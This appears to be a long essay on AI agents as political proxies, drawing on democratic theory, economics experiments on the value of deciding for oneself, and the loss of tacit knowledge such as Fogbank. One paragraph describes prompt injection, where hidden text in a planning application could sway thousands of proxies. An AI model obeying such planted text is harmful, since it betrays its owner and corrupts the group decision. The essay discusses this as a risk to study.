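In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) defined what a good proxy would have to do. One possible standard is a clone that, in every situation, is as likely as its owner to make any given remark. They thought this was too strict, because much of what people say doesn't affect the group's decision. Checking remarks one at a time could also miss small errors that add up over a long exchange.

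They preferred to compare where the discussion ends up. Let *π* be the way the real participants behave, and *π′* the way the group behaves once proxies replace some or all of them. Let *τ* be the procedure that turns what they say into a decision, and *Q* the amount each participant gains from each possible decision. The proxies are as good as the people if

E[*Q* | *π*, *τ*] = E[*Q* | *π′*, *τ*]

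for every procedure and every set of gains under consideration, where E is the average over possible decisions, weighted by probability. The largest gap between the two sides measures how badly the proxies represent their owners.

Jarrett and colleagues tested proxies on records of British people discussing political questions. In each session, three to five people wrote down their opinions, and an AI mediator drafted a statement they might all accept. Each person then wrote a critique, and the mediator revised the statement. The researchers replaced only the critiques, using language models they had trained on 1,332 sessions and tested on 330 others with different people and questions. Another model estimated how much each participant would agree with the final statement. Critiques from the trained models left these estimates almost unchanged, while critiques from models without this training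 lowered them considerably.

So a proxy can come close to this standard, at least in a narrow task. But the standard leaves out anything that doesn't affect the decision, and in a large group that includes most of what any one person does. Suppose Ana and 10,000 other residents are choosing between a road and school repairs. If each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, Ana's vote decides the outcome about once in 125 times. If each is 52% likely to favor the school, her vote decides it about once in 375,000 times. In that case, a proxy that failed to vote would give Ana almost the same expected result as a perfect one.

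The standard would expose the forgetful proxy if the procedures included one in which Ana decided alone. With only the votes that a town actually holds, a useless proxy could look nearly perfect, though Ana would still have good reason to be annoyed with it. Jarrett and colleagues built their proxies to simulate decisions. They did not suggest that matching outcomes was enough for real politics, and they wrote that they were not advocating the proxies as substitutes for human accountability.

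### Good decisions

If self-government matters only because it leads to good decisions, Ana seems to lose nothing by staying in her garden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* describes several ways voting might lead to good decisions. One is that rulers have to consider the interests of people whose votes they need. Black Americans, for example, secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the vote in 1965. Amartya Sen pointed out that no independent democracy with a relatively free press has had a substantial famine. Politicians would have the same reasons to respond to people's interests if accurate proxies cast the votes.

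Another argument rests on a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet. Suppose voters choose between two options, each voter is more likely than not to be right, and their mistakes are independent. Then the larger the group, the more likely the majority is to be right. With 10,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Perfect proxies would preserve this advantage, since each would make only its owner's mistakes. But if imperfect proxies were built on the same AI model, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the advantage might be lost.

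However, it is unclear what "as Ana would have voted" means. Suppose she would have arrived at the meeting in favor of the road, listened to a bus driver explain which children walk along it, and voted for the school. A proxy that follows the opinion she held at home has to vote for the road, but one that follows the vote she would have cast at the meeting has to predict what the bus driver would have said. If everyone stays at home, the proxies have to predict the entire discussion.

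In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) doubt that proxies could replace political argument between people. When people argue, opponents bring out information that would otherwise stay hidden, and people who know different things correct one another. An inventive politician may also propose something that nobody wanted until they heard it. Lazar and Manuali accept that AI agents might achieve some of this if they had their own virtual political world to argue in. Better technology could therefore remove this objection, and someone who cares only about good decisions should then welcome proxies.

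### Equal standing

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano (not the Paul Christiano of the strategy-stealing assumption) defends democracy as a form of public equality. He argues that people are biased and often mistaken about their own and others' interests, and that they need to be able to see that others are treating them as equals. When they disagree about how to run their shared society, he thinks only giving each person an equal say can meet this need.

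A voting system can produce the same outcome as an equal vote without treating people as equals. John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for educated people. If Ana's town gave each graduate two votes, the budget might be the same, but the other residents would have a lower standing.

Giving everyone one proxy might be fairer than electing representatives. *What Role Can Equality Play in the Justification of Representative Democracy?* (2018) argues that representative democracy is inherently problematic for equality. Under that system, a few officials rule largely as they see fit between elections, whereas Ana's proxy would have one vote, like everyone else's. Proxies could also speak for people who rarely get to meetings. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, note that town halls favor people with time, confidence and speaking skill, and tend to exclude working parents, shift workers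 and non-native speakers.

But Thomas Christiano requires that people be able to see their equality. Ana can count raised hands in a hall, but she can't tell whether her neighbor's proxy follows her neighbor's wishes, because she doesn't know them. Even if every proxy in town were perfect, the residents would have to take that on trust. Inspectors and published test results would help, though most people find a show of hands easier to check.

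Niko Kolodny also bases democracy on equality, but is concerned with relationships in which some people rank above others. Power over the use of force matters especially, because it usually determines who gets other kinds of power. In *Rule Over None II* (2014), he denies that democracy is justified by giving people what they want, realizing a kind of self-government, or offering valuable civic activities. On this view, it would matter who could alter the proxies, though it may not matter that Ana stayed in her garden. A company that could change 10,000 votes with one software update would have a power over the residents that none of them had over it, even if it never used that power.

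People could also influence the proxies from outside. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) investigates prompt injection, in which someone plants text that changes the behavior of any AI system that reads it. A property developer who hid such text in a planning application might sway thousands of proxies at once. And if proxies bargain as well as vote, owners may gain from giving them more aggressive instructions. In simulated budget talks, agents had more influence when told to write more or cooperate less (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, 2026). People without agents could also be at a disadvantage if governments design public services around agents (*Agentic Inequality*, 2025).

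Even with equal, honest proxies, a minority could lose every vote. Thomas Christiano thinks such a minority does not have public equality, even if the majority means well. Perfect proxies would reproduce the same defeat each year for as long as people's opinions stayed the same, while a minority that meets its opponents at least has a chance to change their minds.

### Authorization and accountability

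Hanna Pitkin defined representing people as making them present again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, she thought a representative should promote the interests of people who are themselves "capable of action and judgment". The representative can act without instructions, but the wishes of the people represented must be able to make a difference, and those people should normally have no objection to what the representative does in their name.

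Philosophers distinguish delegates, who follow their constituents' wishes, from trustees, who use their own judgment. Ana's proxy is a pure delegate. Edmund Burke, the best-known defender of trustees, would have thought it a poor representative, because he believed a member of Parliament owed voters his judgment and betrayed them if he followed their opinion instead. But an AI trustee that overruled Ana whenever it knew better would be much closer to the administrator she was trying to avoid.

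By Pitkin's standard, a proxy could represent Ana while she gardens, as long as she can object and her objection counts. A proxy can fail this test even if it votes exactly as she would. Suppose a company secretly builds a model of Ana from her messages and uses it to cast the same vote she would have cast. Nobody would say that she had governed, because she never authorized the model and cannot dismiss something she doesn't know about.

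Accountability is harder to arrange. Voters can threaten to remove a politician who wants to stay in office, but that threat may not influence a proxy. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge describes another approach, in which people choose a representative who already shares their aims and then expect explanations. In its most demanding form, both sides ask questions to find out whether they still agree. Proxies might be better at this than politicians, since a proxy could discuss the budget with Ana for as long as she liked.

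Residents also answer to one another. Someone who votes in the hall to close a school may meet its pupils' parents on the way out. Lazar and Manuali suspect that much of the benefit of deliberation comes from meeting in person, where people are somewhat accountable to each other. If Ana learns how her proxy voted from the next day's newspaper, she can give the parents its reasons, but she may never have considered whether those reasons were good.

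A person who has chosen a proxy, hears its reasons and can overrule it has at least as much control as someone represented by a politician. If voters govern themselves through elected representatives, she governs herself through her proxy. This comparison will not persuade people who think that voters hardly govern at all.

### Most decisions are already made without us

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) bases its case on how little citizens now decide. A whole community shares one representative, who gets only occasional and rather crude signals of what its members want. Parents care about their children's education, but most have no time to read the assigned textbooks, let alone influence which ones are chosen. In a modern state, nobody can form an opinion on more than a small part of what the government does.

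A proxy could vote on its own when its owner's past choices made her view clear, and ask her otherwise. It could also guess her answer to a new question and check the guess with her, so both learned how often it needed to ask. People who cared a lot about one issue could vote on it themselves. Ballots might contain hundreds of questions, with more options than yes and no.

Lazar and Manuali agree that AI proxies could surely follow people's preferences more faithfully than politicians do, and they think the experiment is worth running. But they conclude that using AI agents as political representatives seems, on first principles, a bad idea. One of their objections is that the losing side would have little reason to accept the result. This objection is persuasive when an AI system writes a compromise by a method that nobody can inspect. It is weaker when proxies simply vote, since anyone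 can understand a count, but the losers could still doubt that the winning proxies had voted as their owners wished.

How much people gain or lose depends on what the proxy replaces. If a citizen's proxy votes on a national tax law, it gives her some influence over a decision that officials would otherwise have made without her. If it votes in a town meeting, it replaces her at a meeting she could have attended herself.

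A proxy that consults its owner only when it is unsure will ask Ana about unfamiliar questions and skip those on which she has voted the same way for years. It therefore gives her no occasion to reconsider her views on those questions, though people sometimes discover in conversation that a view they have held for years is wrong.

### What taking part does to people

Mill thought that taking part in government improves people, though he defended despotism over peoples he considered backward. Participants have to weigh interests other than their own and apply rules meant for the common good. Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* calls this the formation of citizens and contrasts it with aggregation, which means collecting people's preferences and turning them into decisions. It argues that most projects on AI and democracy improve only aggregation.

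In ancient Athens, the Assembly was open to every citizen and met about forty times a year. A council of 500 citizens chosen by lot prepared its business, and most male citizens served on the council for a year. A few professional administrators could have decided faster, but according to this account, the Athenians accepted the delay because much of their political system was meant to shape people into citizens.

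Alexis de Tocqueville, who traveled in America in the 1830s, thought that people learn to govern a country by governing small things together. He admitted that juries were slower than judges and made more legal errors, but he valued them because they taught jurors to take responsibility for what they did. In France, the monarchy had controlled local affairs for centuries, so the French were badly out of practice at governing themselves when the revolution came.

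Tocqueville feared that democratic citizens might willingly give up this practice to a "tutelary power", a mild and far-sighted government that would look after them without tyrannizing them, until they became "a flock of timid and industrious animals". An AI administrator that ran the town well for thirty years would fit this description closely. Proxies differ because they follow what people want and have no plan of their own for them. But the residents might end up in much the same condition, since 10,000 proxies would give them no more practice than the administrator would.

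Making the proxy more accurate cannot solve this problem. Lazar and Manuali write that nobody can develop civic virtue by delegating politics to an AI agent. They also object that proxies treat people's preferences as fixed. Designers could partly correct that by letting owners update their views, but owners would still miss the experience of changing their minds through meeting people who disagree with them. Lazar and Manuali think this experience is valuable for its own sake, because it can turn a bargain between factions into something closer to a shared will.

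Lack of practice also makes it unclear what a perfect proxy should do. After twenty years in the garden, Ana knows less about roads, schools and her neighbors than if she had kept attending meetings. A proxy that copies her present opinions will vote with the same gaps in knowledge. If it instead votes as she would have after twenty years of meetings, it represents a hypothetical Ana, and the real Ana may disagree with its votes.

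The argument from formation is weakened by its dependence on factual claims about what politics does to people. Some critics of democracy, including the philosopher Jason Brennan, think politics harms people's character and relationships. The Athenian Assembly once voted to kill the people of Mytilene, but reversed the decision the next day. Only about a tenth of the people under Athenian rule could take part in politics, and others, including slaves, did much of the work. Cosmos Institute also accepts that modern democracies do little to form citizens. A person who votes once every four years would lose very little practice by using a proxy, far less than someone who regularly attends town meetings.

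### A budget decided by 10,000 proxies

Suppose Ana's town has 10,000 voters and $1 million to spend on either a road or school repairs. If each voter spoke for two minutes, the meeting would last about two weeks without a break. In practice, a few hundred people would come and the rest would have no say. With proxies, every voter's preference is counted. The proxies infer from their owners' past choices that 5,100 voters prefer the school repairs and 4,900 prefer the road, so the town repairs the school.

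If the residents took no part in the decision beyond owning a proxy, the town may still have decided well, and the votes were equal. But the residents didn't authorize the proxies or learn anything about running a town. They are in much the same position as people whose administrator takes excellent opinion polls.

Letting owners instruct their proxies changes this considerably. Each resident can now choose to use a proxy and tell it what to do, or to vote in person. Ana has to work out what she thinks about the road, even if she does so alone in ten minutes. Her instructions can also reflect facts that her past choices could not reveal, such as a new job that requires her to drive.

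Review matters because real proxies make mistakes. Suppose the proxies misread 3% of the school's supporters, or 153 people, as supporters of the road, but make no opposite errors. The road then wins by 5,053 to 4,947. If owners can check their votes before the result becomes final, at least 54 of the 153 must correct the error for the school to win. If only one in ten of them checks, the town will build the road. Errors that affected both sides equally would have done little harm. Owners would have a reason to check even if their proxies were perfect, because they could not otherwise know that.

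Once the owners also talk to each other, their options may change. A parent explains that children cross the old road to reach the school. A builder says that repairing the roof would cost half what the council expected. Somebody proposes paying for the roof, a safe crossing and the worst stretch of road, and 7,000 residents vote for that. No proxy could have found this preference in its owner's past choices, because nobody had it before they talked. Someone also had to get the new proposal onto the ballot, and accurate proxies do nothing to limit the power of whoever controls the ballot.

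| What owners do | Good decisions | Equal standing | Authorization and accountability | Formation of citizens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Likely, if the options are good and the proxies accurate | Equal votes that nobody can check | Neither | None |
| Instruct | Proxies learn of recent changes | Equal votes, if the proxies are equally good | Authorization, but errors go unnoticed | A little, in private |
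| Instruct and review | Owners can catch errors | Each owner can check one vote | Both | Slightly more |
| Instruct, review and talk | People can correct each other and propose new options | Depends on who can attend and speak | Both, and neighbors can ask for reasons | Much of what a town meeting provides |

Talking would achieve much less if residents could neither instruct their proxies nor overrule them, because they would not be deciding anything.

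Instruction, review and discussion also take up most of the time proxies were supposed to save. Proxies can vote in seconds, but owners may need several days to check the result and weeks to talk it over. Owners could manage this for one budget a year. But if the proxies made a thousand decisions a day to keep up with a fast economy, an owner would need almost 17 hours to spend a minute on each. With ten minutes a day, she could check one in a hundred.

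## Experiments and surveys on wanting to decide for oneself

People with AI proxies might check them because they enjoy deciding, or only because they fear the proxies' mistakes. These motives are hard to tell apart in everyday life because people who make a decision themselves usually expect a better result. Economists have tried to separate the motives by measuring what people will give up to decide for themselves when doing so doesn't improve the result.

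### Putting a price on a decision

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a method that later researchers copied. They made 69 participants, mostly students in Zurich, principals and paired each with another participant, the agent. One member of each pair chose between two projects and decided how much effort to put into the chosen one. Effort was a number from 0 to 100 that set the project's percentage chance of success, and whoever chose it paid for it. In most rounds, principals earned more from one project and agents from the other.

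The principal started with the right to decide. The experimenters asked her for the lowest effort by the agent at which she would hand over that right. The agent had already chosen an effort, which she could not see. If it met her minimum, the agent's decisions counted, and otherwise hers did. She therefore had a reason to state her minimum honestly, because a false one could leave her with the arrangement she liked less.

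In one round, success paid the principal 220 points with her favorite project and 190 with the agent's, and failure paid 100. Suppose she would put in an effort of 60, which costs 36 points. If she keeps the decision, she has a 60% chance of 184 points and a 40% chance of 64, or 136 on average. If she hands it to an agent whose effort is 40, she has a 40% chance of 190 and a 60% chance of 100, which is also 136 on average. A principal who cared only about her average earnings would therefore set the minimum effort she requires from an agent at 40. One who set it at 60 would turn down agents who could earn her nearly 154 points, in order to keep a decision worth 136.

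She might do this because she dislikes risk or cares what the agent earns, so the second part of the experiment removed the decision. The experimenters turned each principal's choices into 20 lotteries, two for each of ten rounds. One lottery in each pair had the payoffs and odds she would face if she kept the decision, and the other had those she would face if she delegated it to an agent who just met her minimum. She saw the lotteries in random order, without learning where they came from, and named the smallest guaranteed payment she would accept in place of each.

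At her minimum, keeping the decision and handing it over are equally good for her. If deciding means nothing to her, she should value the two lotteries in a pair equally. If she wants 154 points for the delegation lottery and 136 for the other, she needs the extra 18 points to make up for losing the decision. Her attitudes to risk and to other people's earnings affect both parts of the experiment, so they cannot explain the difference.

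On average, principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more highly. The average was positive in all ten rounds, but individuals varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15.6 percentage points. About 83% of principals valued deciding positively and 16% negatively. The premium was 7.1% when Bartling and colleagues compared the lotteries' average payoffs instead of principals' valuations.

The experiment also tested other explanations. People who hated losses more did not value deciding more. Principals also did not seem to think they could control chance, since 91% would pay nothing to roll the dice themselves.

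The premium was lowest when principal and agent wanted different things and higher in rounds where their interests largely or completely agreed, the opposite of what many people would expect. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people feel more comfortable making decisions that also help the other person. If the same holds outside the laboratory, residents would still want to govern their town even if an AI administrator shared their goals.

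The premium was small, averaging about 27 points, or 1.60 Swiss francs, in sessions that paid about 75 francs. It roughly doubled when the experimenters doubled the payoffs, so people were not just paying a fixed token amount. But an increase from about one franc to two is little evidence of what someone would give up to keep governing a town for thirty years.

### A simpler test with a smaller result

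Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023), in *Intrinsic Preferences for Autonomy*, used a shorter method with 1,395 people online. Each person first made ten choices between two lotteries, while a program adjusted one lottery until the person liked both about equally. The person then made ten more choices between picking one of the two lotteries themselves at a stated price and letting a stranger pick. Letting the stranger pick would not leave anyone with a worse lottery, because each person liked the two about equally.

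People would pay an average of 4.8% of what the choice was worth to them, or about ten pence on typical winnings of about two pounds. About 55% would pay something to choose, 19% would pay nothing, and more than a quarter would pay to have somebody else choose. Age and income made little difference. Some people had answered inconsistently, so the program may have wrongly identified which lotteries they liked equally. For reasonably consistent people, this error could account for less than 1% of the value.

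The experiments support the view that people want to decide for themselves, which counts against the claim that people value process only for its results. The estimates of how strongly they want this differ, possibly because the people in Zurich also affected somebody else's earnings and chose how hard to work, while those online only picked a lottery for themselves. People may also care least about deciding when they like both options equally, and the online method makes them decide in exactly that case.

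### Independence or self-reliance

Why people want to decide affects whether an AI administrator could satisfy them. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the Zurich experiment with 274 principals, about half in France and half in Japan, and varied the agent. In one version the agent was a person, as before. In another it was a computer program that chose its effort at random. In the last, the program made the decisions but a person received the agent's earnings.

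A principal facing only a program has no other person to be independent of or have power over. If she still pays to keep the decision, she must want to make it herself, which Ferreira and colleagues called self-reliance. When a second person is added who only receives money, the principal can have power over that person, so any increase in the amount she will pay measures her wish for power. When that person can also decide, she has another possible reason to pay, the wish to be independent of someone else's choices.

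| Motive | Value in France, in points | Value in Japan, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reliance | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| Power | 5.9 | −9.5 |
| Independence | −1.1 | −12.1 |

Only self-reliance had a clear effect. The negative values in Japan were statistically weak, but together they imply that principals there gave up about 41 points to stop a program from making a decision and only about 19 to stop a person from making it. The premium ranged from 13% to 25% depending on the country and version, and 89% of principals put a positive value on deciding.

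These principals didn't need to trust the program's judgment, because they knew which project it would pick and it got the decision only if its effort met their minimum. Their premium is therefore some of the best evidence that people want to keep decisions from machines for reasons other than distrust. But the program was little more than a random number generator, and people might feel differently about an AI system that could explain its choices and learn what they wanted.

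Neri and Rommeswinkel's experiment, which measured the value of deciding in another way, suggested that participants cared about independence from other people rather than about having a choice as such. Meemann's thesis *On the economic value of decision rights* (2023) found some support for both motives. People who valued decision rights more tended to want self-determination and, when they stood to lose money, also tended to want others not to interfere.

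The disagreement matters for the town, because a perfectly obedient administrator would satisfy residents who want independence but not those who want self-reliance.

### Deciding in groups

Residents of a town make decisions together, and each has only a small part in them. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, studied shared decisions by repeating the Zurich experiment in Cologne with 60 individual principals and 30 pairs. Each pair could chat for as long as they liked and had to agree on every answer. Individuals valued the right to decide at 17.0% and pairs at 17.6%. The figure for individuals was almost the same as in Zurich.

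The premium differed widely among the pairs. The researchers asked all members afterwards whether they had felt excluded or had given up at some point. In 21 pairs both members answered no, and these pairs valued the decision at a premium of only 8.6%, which was too small to distinguish from zero in four of the ten rounds. In the other nine pairs at least one member answered yes, and the premium was 38.7%.

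Buffat and colleagues conclude that groups that work well together care mostly about results. This is a problem for the view that deciding together is especially valuable, because the pairs that talked most easily were the readiest to hand the decision to an outsider. However, nobody assigned pairs to get along or to quarrel. People who care a lot about control may be harder to agree with, in which case the high premium they put on keeping the decision caused the conflict. The pairs were also strangers choosing effort levels for an afternoon, so the decision did not affect a life they shared.

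### Does a rule work better when people choose it?

People may also follow a rule more willingly if they have chosen it. Comparing groups that voted for a rule with groups that had to accept one isn't enough to test this, because groups that vote for a strict rule may already contain more cooperative people.

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, solved this problem with a lottery. Participants played a game in which each could gain by exploiting a cooperative partner, but both did better if both cooperated than if neither did. They then voted on whether to fine anyone who exploited a cooperative partner. A computer decided at random whether to count the votes. If not, it chose at random whether to introduce the fine. The researchers could then compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether their group had chosen it.

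The fine increased cooperation 40% more when the group had voted for it than when it was imposed. For example, if an imposed fine raised the share of cooperative choices by 20 percentage points, the same fine would raise it by 28 points when the group had voted for it. The vote also told people how cooperative the others were, but the researchers found that this did not fully explain the difference.

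In *The Democracy Effect*, Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei later confirmed the earlier result with another way of allowing for differences between voters. They weighted each type of voter by its share of the whole population. But they found no effect in a new experiment where people did real work and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. Perhaps voting for a rule mainly makes people more confident that others will keep it, which would matter only when people depend on one another.

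The benefit of voting on a rule may also disappear once the people who voted are gone. In the experiment *Inherited Institutions*, people cooperated more under a rule they had chosen by vote. A second generation that inherited the rule without voting on it cooperated no more than people under a rule chosen at random. Similarly, an AI administrator that kept a town's laws unchanged for thirty years might preserve the rules residents had voted for but not the willingness to cooperate that came from voting. It could try to compensate with better rules or stricter enforcement.

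### Advice, coaching and delegation

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) let people choose how much to leave to an AI system. They put 243 people into groups of three to trade colored chips. Each color was worth a different amount to each player, and players knew only their own values. On each turn, one player offered a trade, and the other two accepted or refused it.

Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. The Advisor suggested a move, which the player could change. The Coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. The Delegate made the move itself, and the player could not stop it. Players could also ignore the AI on any turn. Afterwards they said which kind of help they would choose if they played again.

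| Help | Players who would choose it again | Share of the possible gains from trade that groups achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | 54% |
| Coach | 15% | 56% |
| Delegate | 19% | 62% |
| None | 21% | 54% |

Players preferred the Advisor, although groups earned most with the Delegate. Individual players with access to the Delegate earned about 16% more than players without AI. However, the Delegate's advantage was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The figures for groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment.

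Zhu and colleagues think that people lowered their earnings by interfering. Players who asked the Advisor for an offer changed it 29% of the time, and made the trade smaller more often than larger. Only 30.5% of those who used the Coach changed their offer after getting its comments. Yet accepted offers that players made with the Advisor's help created almost as much value as the Delegate's. The Advisor and Delegate games differed more in the offers people made without help, which were better in the Delegate games. Players may have learned from seeing the Delegate's offers, or better traders may have been more likely to ignore the Delegate.

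The researchers call the players' choice a control premium. The Advisor takes more thought than the Delegate, so people seem to accept extra work to stay in charge. One player liked the Advisor because "I still have full control." But the researchers also say the simplest explanation is algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to rely on a program unless they can change its answers. A player who wanted no AI wrote, "I don't trust AI bots."

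The players' choices are weak evidence that they would knowingly give up earnings for control, because the instructions deliberately left out how well the AI played. Someone who picked the Advisor may have expected to earn more with it, and so would not have been giving up anything for control. The players who wanted no AI were also the least confident about their own play before the games began, which fits a general wariness better than pride in their own skill. The AI took about ten seconds of each sixty-second turn to answer, which left less time to consider its advice.

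A smaller experiment comes closer to separating distrust from the wish to decide. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked 20 computer science students to complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files and send emails. Students trusted it least when it had to write and send an email to a professor. They rated their wish for it to ask first at 4.65 on a scale from 1 to 5. Checking which version of an assignment to submit worried them less, although a mistake there could have had worse consequences for them.

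Students also regretted letting the agent act without showing them its plan, even when they thought it had done the task well, so bad work alone does not explain their regret. But this does not prove that they enjoyed deciding. An email cannot be taken back, so they might just have wanted to check it before it was sent.

### What people say they would hand over

Laboratory games leave out most of the decisions that people care about. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks from work and everyday life, including booking travel, finding recipes and getting support when distressed. Each person considered nine tasks, one from each area of life, so the researchers could compare the same person's wishes across areas.

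People were more willing to hand over communication and travel to AI than mental health, physical health and professional work. They wanted more automation when they trusted the AI, had already used AI for the task, or expected to save money. They wanted less when they thought automation would make their lives less fulfilling. This association held after the researchers controlled for trust, which suggests that people who hold on to a task are not always worried about how well the AI would do it. Privacy worries had no separate effect after the researchers controlled for the other factors.

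Many people were happy for AI to carry out much of a task, provided they could supervise it or make the final decision. Workers seem to feel similarly about their jobs. Wheeler and colleagues cite a study by Shao and colleagues of 844 tasks in 104 occupations, in which workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half the tasks, they wanted more human control than experts thought necessary.

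Everyone in the survey had used AI before, so they were probably more open to it than the general public. In the Pew Research Center's 2025 national survey, which Wheeler and colleagues also cite, concern about the spread of AI outweighed excitement for half of American adults, and most wished for more say over its use in their own lives. But respondents give up nothing by asking for more control in a survey, and some may want it only as protection against bad results.

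What people say also differs from what they do. Despite the public's worries, more than 70% of conversations with ChatGPT are about matters outside work. In the trading experiment, far more players preferred the Advisor than any other kind of help, but 28% of players never used it to make an offer when they had it. People may delegate more than they say they want to because it is convenient, or less because they forget that help is available.

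None of these surveys measured whether people would let AI run their town. The closest evidence comes from *Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025), in which 4,902 people in ten countries compared sets of options that other people might have. An overwhelming majority valued freedom for its own sake, and most judged how free a person was by the number of options. An AI administrator could give residents plenty of options in their private lives while making every public decision itself, so someone could value freedom in this sense and still not mind losing their say in public decisions.

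### An experiment that could separate the motives

A better experiment could offer a participant two options that she likes equally, as in the online study by Freundt and colleagues, so that neither a coin toss nor an AI system could choose badly. It would ask how much she would pay to choose for herself instead of tossing a coin, and then how much she would pay to choose for herself instead of letting the AI choose. The first amount would measure her wish to decide, and any extra in the second amount would measure her dislike of AI.

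The experimenters would next offer her two options, one of which she preferred. In one version she would know nothing about the AI's past performance. In another she would see its record, and the experimenters would promise to make up any loss if it chose the worse option for her. Any fall in her price between the first version and the second would measure how much she had distrusted the AI.

Suppose she would pay $5 to avoid having the coin decide and $6 to avoid having the AI decide when the options are equally good. When the options differ, she would pay $15 to avoid an AI she knows nothing about, but only $8 once she has seen its record and has the guarantee. Of the $15, about $7 is then distrust, $1 is dislike of AI, $5 is the wish to decide even when little depends on it, and $2 is the additional value of deciding something that matters.

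Researchers would have to leave the laboratory to learn how much people value deciding over a longer period. They could offer members of housing cooperatives money to hand over their say in one budget decision, a year of decisions, or five years of decisions. Carrying out a few of the offers at random would give everyone a reason to answer honestly. Members might want five times as much money for five years as for one. They might want far more if they cared about belonging to a group that governs itself, or less if they mostly found meetings tiresome. The researchers could also ask members beforehand which decisions they would delegate, and then record which ones they did delegate.

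At the end of the period, the researchers would ask everyone for a price again, including members who had kept making decisions. If only those who had handed over their decisions now asked for less, deciding might have mattered less to them than they had expected, or they might have lost the habit or skill of taking part. The researchers could look into this by returning the decisions to some of them for a year and then asking again.

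## How crafts, languages and tacit knowledge are lost

If the members of a housing cooperative stopped making decisions for five years, they could relearn how from another cooperative that had never stopped. But if a whole society stopped during a thirty-year accumulation period, it might have nobody to learn from. Whether its wealth could then restore the practice is partly a factual question, and there are many past cases of people wanting a lapsed skill or language back.

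Suppose the fishing village stops building its boats. It loses its unbroken community of builders. It also loses information if nobody keeps the plans, and skill if nobody can turn those plans into a good boat. Information is clearly bankable, because villagers can store it easily and use it whenever they like. They can sometimes recover the skill, though it is hard to predict how much time and effort that will take. They can never restore the unbroken community.

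### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is skill that people pass on by practice and example, because writing does not fully capture it. Most adults can ride a bicycle, but few can explain how, and children learn by practising while somebody holds the saddle. Explicit knowledge, such as a formula or a drawing, can pass between people who never meet.

*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996) includes a study, written with Graham Spinardi, of how much tacit knowledge goes into designing nuclear weapons. The two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. The physics is in textbooks, and designers simulate explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines, but the designers insisted that these programs were only approximations. One thought they explained 95% of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half.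 Designers needed judgment to know which results to trust, and younger designers learned it by working beside older ones.

A new designer with a background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to put everything the job required into a classified textbook and failed, because "It's too dynamic." In the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good designers. Factory workers relied on tacit knowledge too. Before bonding metal parts for one warhead, they had to strip all the oxide from a surface, and no instrument could detect when the oxide was gone as well as a person watching for the metal to turn shiny and then slightly hazy.

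If a country stopped designing weapons for two generations, the tacit knowledge needed to design them might die with the people who had it. MacKenzie and Spinardi found this hopeful, because a government that wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent much of what it could no longer copy. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, likewise counts the loss of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse. The same difficulty should worry the villagers, who would have to reinvent much of what they let die out.

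Some evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the atomic bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists and Stalin gave their work top priority, but the copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original, as MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb, and the British design turned out noticeably different.

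The delays are weaker evidence than they seem. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, and perfect instructions would not have made that quick. The American designers also had a motive to stress their own judgment, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing and some feared for their jobs. MacKenzie and Spinardi raised this problem themselves, and they accepted that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude bomb fairly quickly. Judgment matters most for compact modern warheads, which leave little margin for error. Similarly, villagers might manage with a book if they only want a boat that floats, but they would probably need a teacher to build one as good as their grandparents' best.

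### Making Fogbank again

The United States later had to relearn how to make a secret material, code-named Fogbank, used in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s, then closed the plant and dismantled everything except a small pilot facility. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began a program to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who understood it had retired or left, according to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

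The NNSA considered an easier substitute but dropped the idea, confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. In a review of another warhead program, the agency warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" was often wrong. It built a new plant and reconstructed the process from old records. In March 2007 it found problems with its final batches. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, citing a Los Alamos journal, reports that the new process had made the material too pure. The warhead needed an impurity that the old process had left in, and engineers had to work out how to put it back.

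The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the problems with Fogbank cost $69 million. About $22 million went on fixing the Fogbank process and $23 million on developing a substitute after all. The other $24 million kept an assembly plant on standby for a year, which included maintaining technicians' skills while they had no refurbished warheads to assemble.

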